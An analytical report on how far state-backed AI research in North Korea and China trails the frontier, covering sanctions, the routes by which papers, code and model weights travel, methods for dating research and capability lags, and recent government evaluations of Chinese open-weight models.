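# How far state-backed AI research in isolated countries lags behind the frontier, and how publication shortens the lag

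## How AI research reaches an isolated country

North Korea has worked on artificial intelligence (AI) since the 1990s but lets outsiders see only fragments of the work, so analysts abroad have little evidence for estimating how many years behind it is. They faced this problem again in October 2026, when Kim Il Sung University in Pyongyang exhibited a chatbot. Tom's Hardware reported in *North Korea shows off new 'Fountain of Wisdom' AI chatbot* that nobody outside the country could tell whether the chatbot's makers had trained their own model or adapted a foreign one.

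The frontier is the most advanced AI work known at a given date, whether a method, a result or a model. A follower is a research group that reproduces or adapts frontier work, and the lag is the time between a dated frontier event and the matching follower event. An isolated country is one largely cut off from foreign science, hardware and networks by sanctions, its own choice or both. A follower in such a country cannot start until the frontier work arrives in some form, so the lag is at least as long as the work takes to arrive, which depends on the route.

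### How a language model is made

A neural network is a program built from many small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, adds the products and one more stored number, *b*, and passes the sum through a simple function *f*. For inputs x₁ to xₙ, the output is *f*(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). The stored numbers *w* and *b* are the network's parameters, usually called weights, and a computer sets them through training. It feeds the network examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this a very large number of times.

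A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, typically with billions of weights, that has learned to predict the next piece of a text. ChatGPT, a chatbot from the American company OpenAI, runs on one. Engineers measure the computation used in training in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Most training is done on graphics processors (GPUs), chips first designed to draw images, which carry out thousands of these operations at once. Answering one question with a trained model takes a tiny fraction of the computation used to train it, which matters a good deal to a country short of GPUs.

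Some developers keep their weights private and let customers use the model only over the internet. Others publish them as open weights, a file that anyone can download, run and adapt. For a model with 7 billion weights, at two bytes each, the file is 14 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick.

Anyone with the file can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data for a particular use. *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research*, a survey by Kim Hyuk that the American think tank 38 North published in January 2024, gives the example of a foreign model that detects objects in an aerial setting. A North Korean group could in theory train it further on data about military objects, without the original training data and with much less storage and computing power. Kim does not claim to have observed this.

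Distillation requires access to a strong model's outputs, but not its weights. A developer puts many questions to the strong model, saves the answers and trains a second model on them, which gives the second model some of the first one's abilities.

### What cuts North Korea off

The main legal barrier to scientific contact with North Korea is UN Security Council *Resolution 2321*, adopted in November 2016 after a North Korean nuclear test. Paragraph 11 requires all member states to suspend scientific and technical cooperation with anyone who is officially sponsored by North Korea or represents it. Medical exchanges are exempt. In nuclear science, aerospace and advanced manufacturing, the Council's sanctions committee must approve each activity. In every other field, the cooperating state itself determines that the activity will not help the nuclear or missile programmes and notifies the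 committee in advance.

Paragraph 11 does not mention AI, so ordinary AI research seems to fall under the looser rule. In paragraph 10, the Council listed subjects of specialised teaching that could aid weapons work. The list includes materials science and electrical engineering but not computer science, though it is not exhaustive.

Kim Kwang Hyok, who directs the AI institute at Kim Il Sung University, describes stricter limits. He told a pro-Pyongyang outlet in Japan that AI is "a core area under UN Security Council sanctions" and that cooperation faces significant obstacles, according to The Moscow Times article *North Korea Seeks AI Collaboration With Russia* (2025). He has an interest in blaming sanctions, but foreign partners do have reasons for caution beyond the wording of the resolution. 38 North warns that a company working with a North Korean surveillance-camera firm could end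 up on the US Entity List, a trade denylist, and lose access to American technology.

Russia, by contrast, signed a treaty with North Korea in June 2024 that names AI, in Article 10, among the fields in which the two states will develop exchanges and encourage joint research. Yoon Hoonhee of the Korea Institute for National Unification points this out in *North Korea's National Cyber–AI Strategy under Kim Jong–un* (윤, 2025). How much the 2016 suspension restricts cooperation in practice therefore depends on the partner country.

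Export controls, under which a government forbids certain items or know-how to leave its territory without a licence, restrict goods more effectively than people. For AI, the most important of these items are advanced GPUs. The evidence that North Korea lacks them is indirect. In the July 2026 issue of its AI newsletter, the Human Rights Foundation relayed a report of possible North Korean advances in surveillance "despite an apparent lack of ability to acquire advanced AI chips". 38 North sees a gap in the controls, which mainly cover physical shipments. Cloud companies rent out computing time on the same class of chip, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and a customer can use it from anywhere with an internet connection.

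Few North Koreans have internet access. The state instead runs a national intranet, Kwangmyong, and a Wi-Fi network, Mirae, that connects only to the intranet. In *Digital Architecture of Control*, Baek (2025) estimates that a fifth of the population uses Mirae, while the internet remains open only to specific users for specific purposes.

Estimates of how many people that means vary widely. *Digital 2026* (2025), by the data firm DataReportal, put the number able to reach foreign websites in late 2025 at fewer than 100,000, out of a population of 26.6 million, and suggested that foreign residents and the political elite probably made up a sizeable part of them. The firm's earlier reports gave "fewer than 10,000" (*Digital 2024*) and "fewer than 1,000" (*Digital 2022*). A hundredfold rise in real access over four years is hard to believe. The figures look more like a loose upper limit that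 the firm has raised twice, and DataReportal cautions against reading trends across its editions.

The number of people authorised to use the internet matters less for estimating the lag than it might seem, because one of them can download a paper or a model for a whole institute, and the intranet can carry the copy further. Yoon reports that by August 2018 institutions, factories and cooperative farms across the country had joined a science and technology network and set up rooms for using it. There is no public information on how quickly foreign material moves through that network. The closed system also generates little training data, a problem that downloads do not solve. Yoon counts this lack of data among the main constraints on North Korean AI, along with weak hardware and chronic power shortages.

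### Who does the research

Most of North Korea's visible AI work comes from a few state bodies. Kim Il Sung University, the country's leading university, set up a High-Technology Development Center in 2014 to work on speech and text recognition, simultaneous interpretation and the analysis of large data sets, according to 38 North. In July 2025 the university renamed its Faculty of Information Science the AI Technology Research Institute (New Atlas, *North Korea launches its own chatbot known as Fountain of Wisdom*). Kim Chaek University of Technology, also in Pyongyang, is the other main source of trained people. Many more universities have started AI programmes since 2018. In July 2025 the party newspaper announced plans for further departments (The Korea Daily, *North Korea to launch AI education through new university programs*).

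The government has a separate Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, founded in 2013, whose name is easily confused with that of the university's institute. It began under a bureau for the information industry and has belonged to the Ministry of Information Industry since 2021. 38 North explains the upgrade as a response to rivalry between agencies, which had held back earlier efforts to digitise the economy.

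State companies turn some of this into products. The Mangyongdae Information Technology Corporation launched two phones in 2020, the Azalea 6 and 7, and claims that they recognise fingerprints, voices, faces and text with deep (many-layered) neural networks. The Yalu River Technology Development Company advertises cameras that use the same technique and says it does joint research with firms from more than 20 countries. These claims rest on the companies' own publicity. Phurunhanul Trading Co., which sells smartphones, worked with Kim Il Sung University on the 2026 chatbot.

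These organisations share staff. Dozens of researchers work at Mangyongdae, most of them from the two universities, so a journal article and a phone feature may come from the same few people. An analyst who counts them as independent evidence for a date will be too confident in that date.

North Korean AI researchers publish in domestic journals, including *Information Science* and *Computer and Program Technology*. The Central Information Agency for Science and Technology in Pyongyang publishes the second. Its January 2024 issue carried an in-depth paper on generative AI (systems that produce text or images), according to NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI*. Military work appears in the open journals only in part, or not at all.

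### The forms in which know-how travels

Frontier work can reach these groups in six forms, and each leaves the recipient with a different amount still to do.

- With a paper, a group can rebuild the method, if it has the skill, the data and the computers to do so.
- With code, it can run the method without rewriting it, and can look up settings that the paper left out.
- With weights, it can use the finished model at once and fine-tune it, without repeating the original training.
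- With a hosted service, where the model stays on its owner's computers, it can put questions and collect the answers, including for distillation, until the owner closes the account.
- With a person who has done the work, it can ask why something failed and watch how an expert proceeds.
- With a machine, it can train and run models of its own, up to the size that the machine can handle.

Papers leave the clearest traces of any route by which AI research reaches North Korea. Yoon went through the first 2025 issues of three North Korean journals and found researchers working with internationally known network designs such as YOLO, which locates objects in pictures, and U-Net, which marks out regions of an image. Such articles show that a design reached the country, but seldom how. A group can build YOLO from a published description, its inventors' code or downloaded weights, and the articles,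 which usually run one or two pages, need not mention which. This makes it hard to credit a short lag to papers alone.

The evidence on hosted services is more ambiguous. In February 2025 the propaganda outlet Voice of Korea showed members of the AI institute at Kim Il Sung University with a program called "GPT-4 Real Case: Writing" on their screens (Jung, 2025, *North Korea shows signs of ramping up ChatGPT use*). The video came out soon after OpenAI decided to ban users from North Korea. The program's title fits teaching material about ChatGPT at least as well as a live connection to it.

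Park Min-ju, a South Korean specialist, went further at a conference that December. She said that North Korean universities use ChatGPT to train hackers and elite computer staff, and that they very probably do so under surveillance, according to *North using generative AI to train hackers, conduct research, experts say* (Korea JoongAng Daily, 2025). Her claims are an expert's inferences about a closed system.

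The barriers restrict some of the six forms much more than others. The Council's suspension of cooperation applies to people, and export controls apply to machines. The company that runs a hosted service can refuse a customer. Papers, code and open weights on a public website require no partner or shipment, and paragraph 11 of Resolution 2321 does not stop a North Korean researcher from reading them. Open weights also avoid part of the hardware problem. According to a 38 North report that New Atlas quotes, some run on modest PCs, though the answers are of lower quality.

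A website cannot supply tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by practice or from colleagues and that written documents do not convey. A paper on a new model normally gives the settings that worked. It rarely lists the many that failed, or explains which odd patterns in the error curve are harmless and which mean that a week of computing is being wasted. Someone who has trained such models recognises these patterns, often without being able to state a rule. Export controls in the United States, the European Union and South Korea cover this kind of transfer. They forbid nationals to give foreigners militarily risky technical assistance, even through conversation, demonstration or letting them look at equipment. 38 North adds that North Korean scholars have already used international conferences to seek such help.

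Model weights complicate the division between written and tacit knowledge. The file contains the result of the developers' skill, so a group without that skill can still run the model and show it at an exhibition. But it may be unable to train a comparable model from scratch, or to repair this one when it fails in a way the manual does not cover. An outsider who sees only the working system cannot tell whether the group has that skill.

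## Choosing what to date and computing the lag

Choosing the two dates is harder than computing the lag between them. Frontier work often appears first as a paper, then as code, then inside a product, and a follower's version can go through the same stages years later. Nobody can check a claim that a country is "four years behind" without knowing which two events were compared and why.

The procedure has five steps.

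1. Choose the frontier event: a particular paper, code release, model or product, with its date.
2. Choose the follower event, such as the submission of a paper or the first showing of a program.
3. Write down what the two must share to count as a match. It is best to do this before searching for follower events, because the standard tends to loosen once a candidate turns up.
4. Subtract the frontier date from the follower date.
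5. Repeat the subtraction with the earliest and latest date that each event could have. The shortest possible lag runs from the latest frontier date to the earliest follower date. The longest runs from the earliest frontier date to the latest follower date.

The kind of lag depends on which events are dated. A research lag runs from a frontier publication to follower work on the same method. A capability lag runs from a frontier model's release to the release of a follower model that performs as well on the same tests. A deployment lag runs from the world's first public product of a given kind to the follower's first product of that kind. One project can have all three lags, and they can differ by years.

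### An invented example

Suppose a foreign laboratory posts a new translation method in June 2017 and releases its code in October 2018. A group in an isolated country submits a paper using the method to a domestic journal in November 2020, and the journal prints it in March 2021. In October 2022 the group shows a translation program at an exhibition.

| From | To | Months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Method posted, June 2017 | Follower paper submitted, November 2020 | 41 |
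| Method posted, June 2017 | Follower paper printed, March 2021 | 45 |
| Method posted, June 2017 | Follower product shown, October 2022 | 64 |
| Code released, October 2018 | Follower paper submitted, November 2020 | 25 |

The best figure for the research lag is 41 months, since the group had finished the work by the time it submitted the paper. The 45-month figure also includes the four months the journal spent handling the paper. If the group built on the released code, 25 months is the better measure of its speed, because the code wasn't available for the first 16 of the 41 months.

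A deployment lag runs from the first foreign product to the group's own, so the 64 months are not a deployment lag. If a foreign company had launched the first translation program of this kind in April 2019, the deployment lag would be 42 months. We can't report a capability lag until someone runs the group's program and the foreign ones on the same test sentences, because an exhibition doesn't provide a score.

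If the journal had left out the submission date, an analyst might allow three to twelve months between submission and printing. That would put submission between March and December 2020 and the research lag at 33 to 42 months. This range is less precise than "45 months", but it includes the correct lag.

### What counts as a match

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates capability lag as the follower model's release date minus the earliest date on which any leading model had matched or exceeded its score. The result depends heavily on the score and on which leading model sets the start date.

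The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of nearly 40 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single number, as *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains. In the September 2026 edition of the index, R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025, scores 139.7. The first American model to score at least that high was OpenAI's o1, which scores 142.7 and was released on 17 December 2024, so by the formula R1 was one month behind.

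Measuring the lag from o1 gives a different answer. No Chinese model in the same table reached o1's score of 142.7 until a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 did on 25 July 2025, seven months after o1. An updated R1 had scored 142.0 in May, with a margin of error that extends above o1's score, so an analyst who accepts a statistical tie as a match would put the lag at five months. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* reports a lag of 4.3 months for the original R1 by comparing it with o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI model that was the first to cross a set threshold.

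The capability lag between American and Chinese reasoning models in this period can correctly be computed as one, four, five or seven months. The one-month figure makes the lag look small because o1 jumped well past R1's level in a single release. Seven months is the straightforward answer to how long China took to do what o1 did.

The post also raises the problem of which date to assign to a lag. A gap that opens in September 2024 and closes in January 2025 could count as the lag for either month. *How far behind are open models?* assigns it to the follower's release, so that recent and old figures are dated by the same rule. The drawback is that a new model can appear ten months behind on one test merely because nobody had closed that gap before.

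The measured lag also depends on the test. SPAR (2026), an AI safety research programme, found that the measured gap between the United States and China varies almost fivefold with the metric. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open weights four months behind on general capability but six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Two general indexes can also disagree. *How far do open weights trail the frontier?* recomputes a published lag curve with Epoch's index and gets a visibly different curve. A single capability lag should therefore be reported with the test used, and an average with its spread. Epoch AI, for example, reports that the Chinese lag since 2023 has averaged seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14.

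### Which way the errors push

Journal delay makes a lag look longer. The overestimate is largest when the frontier date is the day a paper went online and the follower date is the day a printed issue came out, because only the follower date then includes the delay. Using submission dates, where journals print them, removes the problem.

Secret work by the follower has the same effect. If a military institute used a method for three years before a civilian colleague described it, the article's date is three years late. The first public sighting therefore gives only an upper limit on the lag, since the follower may have had the method long before. Secrecy at the frontier makes the lag look shorter than it is. If a company uses a technique privately for a year before publishing it, public dates understate the lag by a year.

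A state company can advertise a feature, or a newspaper can report a system, well before it works reliably. If the working version came later than the announcement, the lag computed from the announcement is a lower limit on the true lag. It is worth waiting for evidence that someone outside the organisation that made the product has used it.

Loose matches usually shorten the measured lag too, because a follower meets an easy standard sooner than a strict one. An analyst who treats running a foreign model as a match for training one can understate the lag by years. But a loose match can also lengthen the measured lag. If a program has gone through eight versions in eight years, and a follower publishes a paper on the eighth a few months after its release, an analyst who matches that paper to the first version will report a lag of about eight years.

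Counting only successes makes the lag look shorter than it is, and the error is easy to miss because methods that were never reproduced don't appear in the data. Suppose a follower reproduced four of ten frontier methods, after three years on average, and has not reproduced the other six in eight years. The average lag over all ten is then at least six years, not three, and it rises for as long as the six remain unmatched. Analysts can avoid this error by listing the frontier methods first, searching for a reproduction of each one, and recording the failures as "more than eight years".

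Test scores also introduce errors. *How far behind are open models?* points out that the first model to cross a threshold probably had some luck on the test. If testers run more frontier models than follower models, the frontier has more chances of a lucky early crossing, which makes the measured lag too long. Self-reported scores distort the lag when only one side's scores are independent. SPAR found that laboratories report results averaging five percentage points above those of independent evaluations, with no significant difference between American and Chinese laboratories. Comparing a follower's self-reported score with an independent frontier score will therefore make the follower look closer than it is.

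There is no reason to expect all these errors to cancel. For a closed country, secrecy and premature announcements probably cause the largest errors, and they bias the estimated lag in opposite directions, which is a reason to report both limits.

### Comparing whole literatures

Pairing events one by one suits a country with a few visible projects. When a country's researchers publish thousands of papers a year, an analyst can instead compare all their papers with all of the leading country's. Min, Zhao and colleagues (2023) made this comparison between China and the US in *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?*, using 712,878 AI papers from 2000 to 2019. They took the papers from DBLP, a database of computer science publications, and kept only those for which they could identify every author's country.

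1. Select the papers whose authors were all in China and the papers whose authors were all in the United States, leaving out joint work.
2. For each country and year, list the keywords of the papers.
3. Take the American list for one year, say 2007, and compare it with the Chinese lists for 2007, 2008, 2009 and so on. Each comparison tests one assumed lag.
4. Score each comparison by its Jaccard similarity, the number of keywords on both lists divided by the number of different keywords on the two lists together. With 300 shared keywords out of 1,000 different ones, the score is 0.3.
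5. Take the assumed lag with the highest score as the lag for that American year.

The lag is the L that maximises |U(y) ∩ C(y + L)| / |U(y) ∪ C(y + L)|, where U(y) is the American list for year y and C(y + L) is the Chinese list L years later.

The American list for 2007 best matched China's list for 2016, a lag of nine years, the longest in the study. The average lag for 2000–2009 was 5.6 years. The lag was five years in 2010 and one year in 2015, and by 2018 it had disappeared. Min and colleagues also looked for American research following Chinese research and did not find it.

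The final lag of zero, for 2018, is weaker evidence than it looks because the data stop in 2019. The American list for 2018 could be compared with only two Chinese lists, those of 2018 and 2019, so the method could not have returned a lag longer than one year. The figure for 2010 is stronger evidence, because lags of up to nine years were possible and the best match was at five.

Differences in the length of the keyword lists can also distort the measured lag. Min and colleagues chose Jaccard similarity because a plain count of shared keywords rises with the number of papers, but it only partly corrects for this. If the American list has 1,000 keywords and the Chinese list has 400, the score cannot exceed 0.4, even if all 400 Chinese keywords are on the American list. A later Chinese list of 1,000 keywords could score as high as 1. Growth in Chinese output can therefore shift the best match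 to a later year even if Chinese researchers took up the same topics without delay. China's purely domestic output of AI papers passed the American figure only in 2014, so this effect probably lengthens the measured lags for the 2000s.

Working on the same topics also doesn't mean doing equally influential work. Min and colleagues measured how often each country's papers reached the most cited fifth of the field, relative to how often they would be expected to given the number of papers it published. The American ratio was almost always above 1.5. China's rose from about 0.5 to nearly 1, so China was still well behind the United States when the topic lag vanished.

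An earlier study by three researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, gives a partial check. In *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China*, Ish, Lohn and Curriden (2019) searched nearly 60 years of abstracts in Scopus, a large publication database, for 64 keywords. They defined the lag for a keyword as the number of years China took to match the number of papers the United States had published on it in a given year, comparing annual counts. In 1987 the American count for "neural network" was 75. China first reached that level in 1993, with 220 papers, so the lag was six years.

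Averaged over the keywords, this lag shrank by about 0.6 years per calendar year and reached zero around mid-2011. The fitted line gives an average lag of roughly four years for 2000–2009, fairly close to the 5.6 years of Min and colleagues, but about one year for 2010, compared with their five. In both studies, China trailed by several years in the early 2000s, but their dates for the end of the lag differ by about seven years.

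Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each study matched. The RAND lag measures the volume of papers, and a country can publish as many papers on "machine learning" as another while still working on questions the other country was studying five years earlier. RAND also uses broad terms, whereas Min and colleagues used the papers' full range of keywords. Joint papers presumably count for both countries in the RAND data, which makes the two look more alike.

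Ish and colleagues also used a second measure, which comes closer to comparing content. They calculated the share of each country's papers that fell under each keyword, then added up the differences between two countries' shares and halved the total. The score runs from 0 for identical mixes of topics to 1 for mixes with nothing in common. By this measure, Chinese research in the 2000s resembled American research of the 1990s more than American research of the same decade, and the two countries moved closer together after 2010. This is evidence of a real lag in topics in the 2000s, though again one that ended before 2018.

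This resemblance does not necessarily mean that Chinese research was behind. China's mix of topics looked dated because American researchers moved away from neural networks faster than Chinese researchers did around 2000. Today's language models are neural networks, so staying with them was hardly a mistake. Ish and colleagues themselves say it is difficult to tell whether Chinese research was any less effective in those years.

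The errors described earlier affect the RAND figures too. A keyword has a lag only if China eventually reached the American count, so the average leaves out keywords on which China never caught up, which shortens it. Searching only in English lengthens the average, because it misses Chinese-language papers that would have shown China catching up earlier. A search for "machine learning" found 4,365 papers from China in Scopus, while the Chinese term found 10,733 in a Chinese database.

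Neither method works when a country publishes few papers. Suppose 5% of a country's AI research is on one topic. With 10,000 papers a year, the observed share will almost always fall between 4.5% and 5.5%. With 20 papers, there is a 36% chance that the topic will not appear at all, and the country will seem to have ignored it. Ish and colleagues had this problem with China before 1990, when it published fewer than 100 English-language papers a year on their topics and its pattern was too noisy to interpret. By one count, there are 161 North Korean AI papers. Even if all of them had appeared in a single year, the total would barely exceed the level at which the Chinese data became usable. For North Korea, an analyst therefore has to go back to individual papers and products and date each match separately.

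### From months to capability points

How much weaker the follower's model is depends on both the lag in months and how fast the frontier was moving. Epoch's index allows a rough conversion from months to a difference in capability. Its scale is arbitrary, so only differences between models are meaningful. According to Globaia, which charts the index, Epoch fixes Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

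Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data up to December 2025, gives 15.5 points a year after April 2024, with a 90% confidence interval of 13 to 18. The conversion is then:

capability gap in points ≈ points per year × lag in months ÷ 12

A six-month lag equals between 7 and 8 points, or 6.5 to 9 across the whole confidence interval. A one-year lag equals 14 or 15 points, slightly more than the gap between OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, and GPT-5, released eleven months later.

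Only a capability lag belongs in this formula. The invented translation group had a research lag of 41 months, but we can't infer its program's score from that, because the group might have applied the method in a tiny model or a very good one.

A long lag has to be converted to points separately for each period, because progress was slower before April 2024, at about 8.3 points a year. If a follower's best model in April 2026 equals the frontier of April 2022, the first two years contribute about 17 points and the last two about 31, for a gap of 48. Applying the recent rate to all four years would give 62. Epoch warns that scores from before 2023 rest on sparse data, so the 48 is rough.

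The formula also tends to underestimate the gap in points when the lag is short. Epoch AI measured a four-month lag for open-weight models since January 2026, with an average gap of 8 points, while the formula gives about 5. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points, while the formula gives fewer than 4. One likely reason is that the frontier moves in jumps. R1 was one month behind o1 by date, which converts to just over 1 point, but the actual difference was 3 because o1 had jumped past R1's level. Where both models have scores, it is better to subtract them than to use the formula.

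Both scores should come from the same edition of the index. Epoch refits the whole scale as it adds models and tests, which can shift earlier scores by a few points. At the current rate of progress, a few points equal two or three months of lag.

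## How long followers have taken to match frontier models

Laboratories with far more money and hardware than any North Korean institute have taken between four months and two years to match a leading language model. These times are a baseline for an isolated country, which would normally take longer.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, on 14 February 2019. OpenAI published a paper and the weights of a much smaller version, but at first held back the full model, its training code and its training text for fear of misuse. In June, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had trained a model of the same size. His model turned out to be clearly weaker than OpenAI's, so the four-month lag in matching GPT-2's size is a poor measure of the lag in matching its performance.

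On 22 August 2019, six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a 1.5-billion-parameter model that they said predicted text about as well as GPT-2. They had rebuilt the training text from web pages linked on Reddit, following the description in OpenAI's paper, and had adapted another research group's training code. They estimated that the computing cost about $50,000. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November.

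GPT-3, which OpenAI described in a paper in May 2020, had more than a hundred times as many weights as GPT-2. Ben Cottier studied how models like it spread, using nine cases including GPT-3 itself, and summarized the results in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. He counted a model as "GPT-3-like" if it was a dense language model (one that uses all its weights for every piece of text) trained with at least roughly as much computation as GPT-3. A poor model could in principle meet this definition, since it depends only on the model's type and the computation used to train it. For a model to count as a replication, its developers also had to set out explicitly to reproduce GPT-3 and succeed.

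Meta AI Research was the first group to do so. Its OPT-175B came out in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3, and Cottier judged the two models equally good. OPT-175B was also the first model of that quality whose weights outsiders could get.

DeepMind had built Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, by December 2020, seven months after GPT-3 was published. It was extending its own line of research, not trying to copy GPT-3. But DeepMind did not publish Gopher until December 2021, so an estimate from publication dates would put the lag at 18 months, 11 months too long.

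In *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (2022), Cottier identifies access to enough computing power as the main obstacle to developing a GPT-3-like model, followed by acquiring the necessary expertise. In *The replication and emulation of GPT-3* (2022), he found that only well-funded companies, and collaborations of companies with universities and government bodies, had developed such models. He also found that the cost of a replication fell considerably in the two years after GPT-3, because GPUs delivered more computation per dollar and other groups published information and software. Some of the 23 months may therefore reflect groups waiting until replication was cheaper.

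OpenAI published papers on GPT-2 and GPT-3 but withheld the full weights of both. Two graduates with borrowed computing time reproduced GPT-2 in six months, while one of the world's richest technology companies took almost two years to reproduce GPT-3. Each paper was probably detailed enough for a skilled group, and the size of the training run accounted for most of the difference in time.

### GPT-4 and o1

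OpenAI disclosed much less about GPT-4, released in March 2023. Its technical report left out the model's size, training data and training method. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing* compares models on WeirdML, a test of writing machine-learning programs for unusual problems. No open-weight model matched GPT-4 on that test until Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4.

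The next large step at the frontier was o1, which OpenAI previewed in September 2024. It works through a problem in a long written chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI said it had trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers. The company released no weights or code and hid the full reasoning from users. DeepSeek nevertheless previewed its own reasoning model that November and released R1, with weights and a paper, in January 2025, four months after the o1 preview. Other defensible choices of start date and test give lags of one to seven months. On the WeirdML benchmark, R1 was the first really capable open reasoning model, but it was still somewhat behind the frontier.

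DeepSeek took only four months, with little published work to draw on, mainly because it had already trained the large general model on which it built R1, DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI estimates that training took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3 and 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the May 2025 version of R1. If the second figure includes the first, as seems likely, the base model accounted for more than four fifths of the computation. A group without such a model would have needed to train or download one first.

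### How far behind open-weight and Chinese models are now

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind the frontier on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, its analysts took the open-weight model with the highest score on the capabilities index and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not yet significantly better than it. The day's lag was the time since that date, and it averaged four months over the period.

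To decide whether one model was "significantly better" than another, the analysts redrew the underlying test results at random many times and recomputed the index each time. They counted an open-weight model as level with a past leader if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these draws. This standard is generous, because a model that is very probably weaker can still pass. When they required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months.

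Epoch AI earlier found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025. The increase to four months is based on five months of data, so it is weak evidence of a trend. Epoch thinks its estimate may be too low, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, and partly because the leading companies do not always release their best models.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tests only hacking skills. It covers two Chinese models: DeepSeek V4-Pro, released in April; and GLM-5.2 from the company Z.ai, released in June. The institute gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, such as working out what a program does without its source code. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. V4-Pro matched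 Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

In the second test, a model had to attack a simulated company network on its own, in 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even when new. UK AISI's headline figure of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2 but understates the lag of V4-Pro, which must be longer than seven months on the network attack. The institute treats the network results as the weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations. Its internal tests of open-weight models from most of 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months.

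In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluates each leading Chinese model soon after release. It treats models like students sitting an exam. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it, and a model one unit above has a 73% chance. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, so it can compare models that have not all taken the same tests.

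For its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI fitted this model to results from 35 AI models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It found V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, released eight months earlier. V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% on three mathematics tests, close to the best American model, but 46% on a partly private test of abstract reasoning where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 79%.

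Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put that model level with GPT-5.2 overall, a lag of six months, and level with Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, a lag of four months. The cyber lag matches the one on UK AISI's short tasks. The overall lags for GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro are not measured on the same scale, and the July results include no test of abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro had done badly, so the shorter lag does not necessarily mean that China gained two months between April and June.

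The most recent government evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), does not give the lag in months. It covers Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. On 41 real flaws in the software inside the Chrome browser, it never achieved the most serious result, running any code on the target, while the best American models did so for 20 flaws on average. Kimi K3 was still far from the frontier, which had jumped in April 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

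The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible explanation for the size of the cyber gap. This is plausible because American companies try to block requests for working attacks, so a follower that learns from their models' answers would have fewer useful examples in this field.

### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of GLM-5.2's lag range from two months to nearly seven. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7, which was two months old, and the newer Opus 4.8. yaroslavvb matches GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier, on a widely used index from the company Artificial Analysis. The government tests put the lag at four months for short cyber tasks, six months overall, and just under seven months for the network attack.

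Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests, especially whether the developer could have prepared for them. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, CAISI measured 75% for GLM-5.2 and 81% for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. DeepSeek's own figures made V4 comparable to models about two months old, while CAISI found it comparable to models about eight months old. CAISI had committed to its list of tests in advance, so it could not have picked the ones on which V4 did badly.

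*How far behind are open models?* found more generally that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also considers whether open-weight models score worse on private tests because testers often use them through outside hosting companies, which may run them badly. CAISI avoided that problem by running both Chinese models on servers it rented, and it checked the setup by reproducing some of the developers' published scores.

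The starting date matters nearly as much. In Epoch's May 2026 table, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released that April, scores 151.6, between GPT-5 at 150.0 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5. Its lag is eight months counting from the release of GPT-5, but five counting from the release of Gemini 3 Pro, which moved the frontier above Kimi's score. CAISI counts from the release of the model that a Chinese one resembles, while Epoch counts from the day the frontier passed the follower's score. This difference explains some of the gap between CAISI's eight months and Epoch's four.

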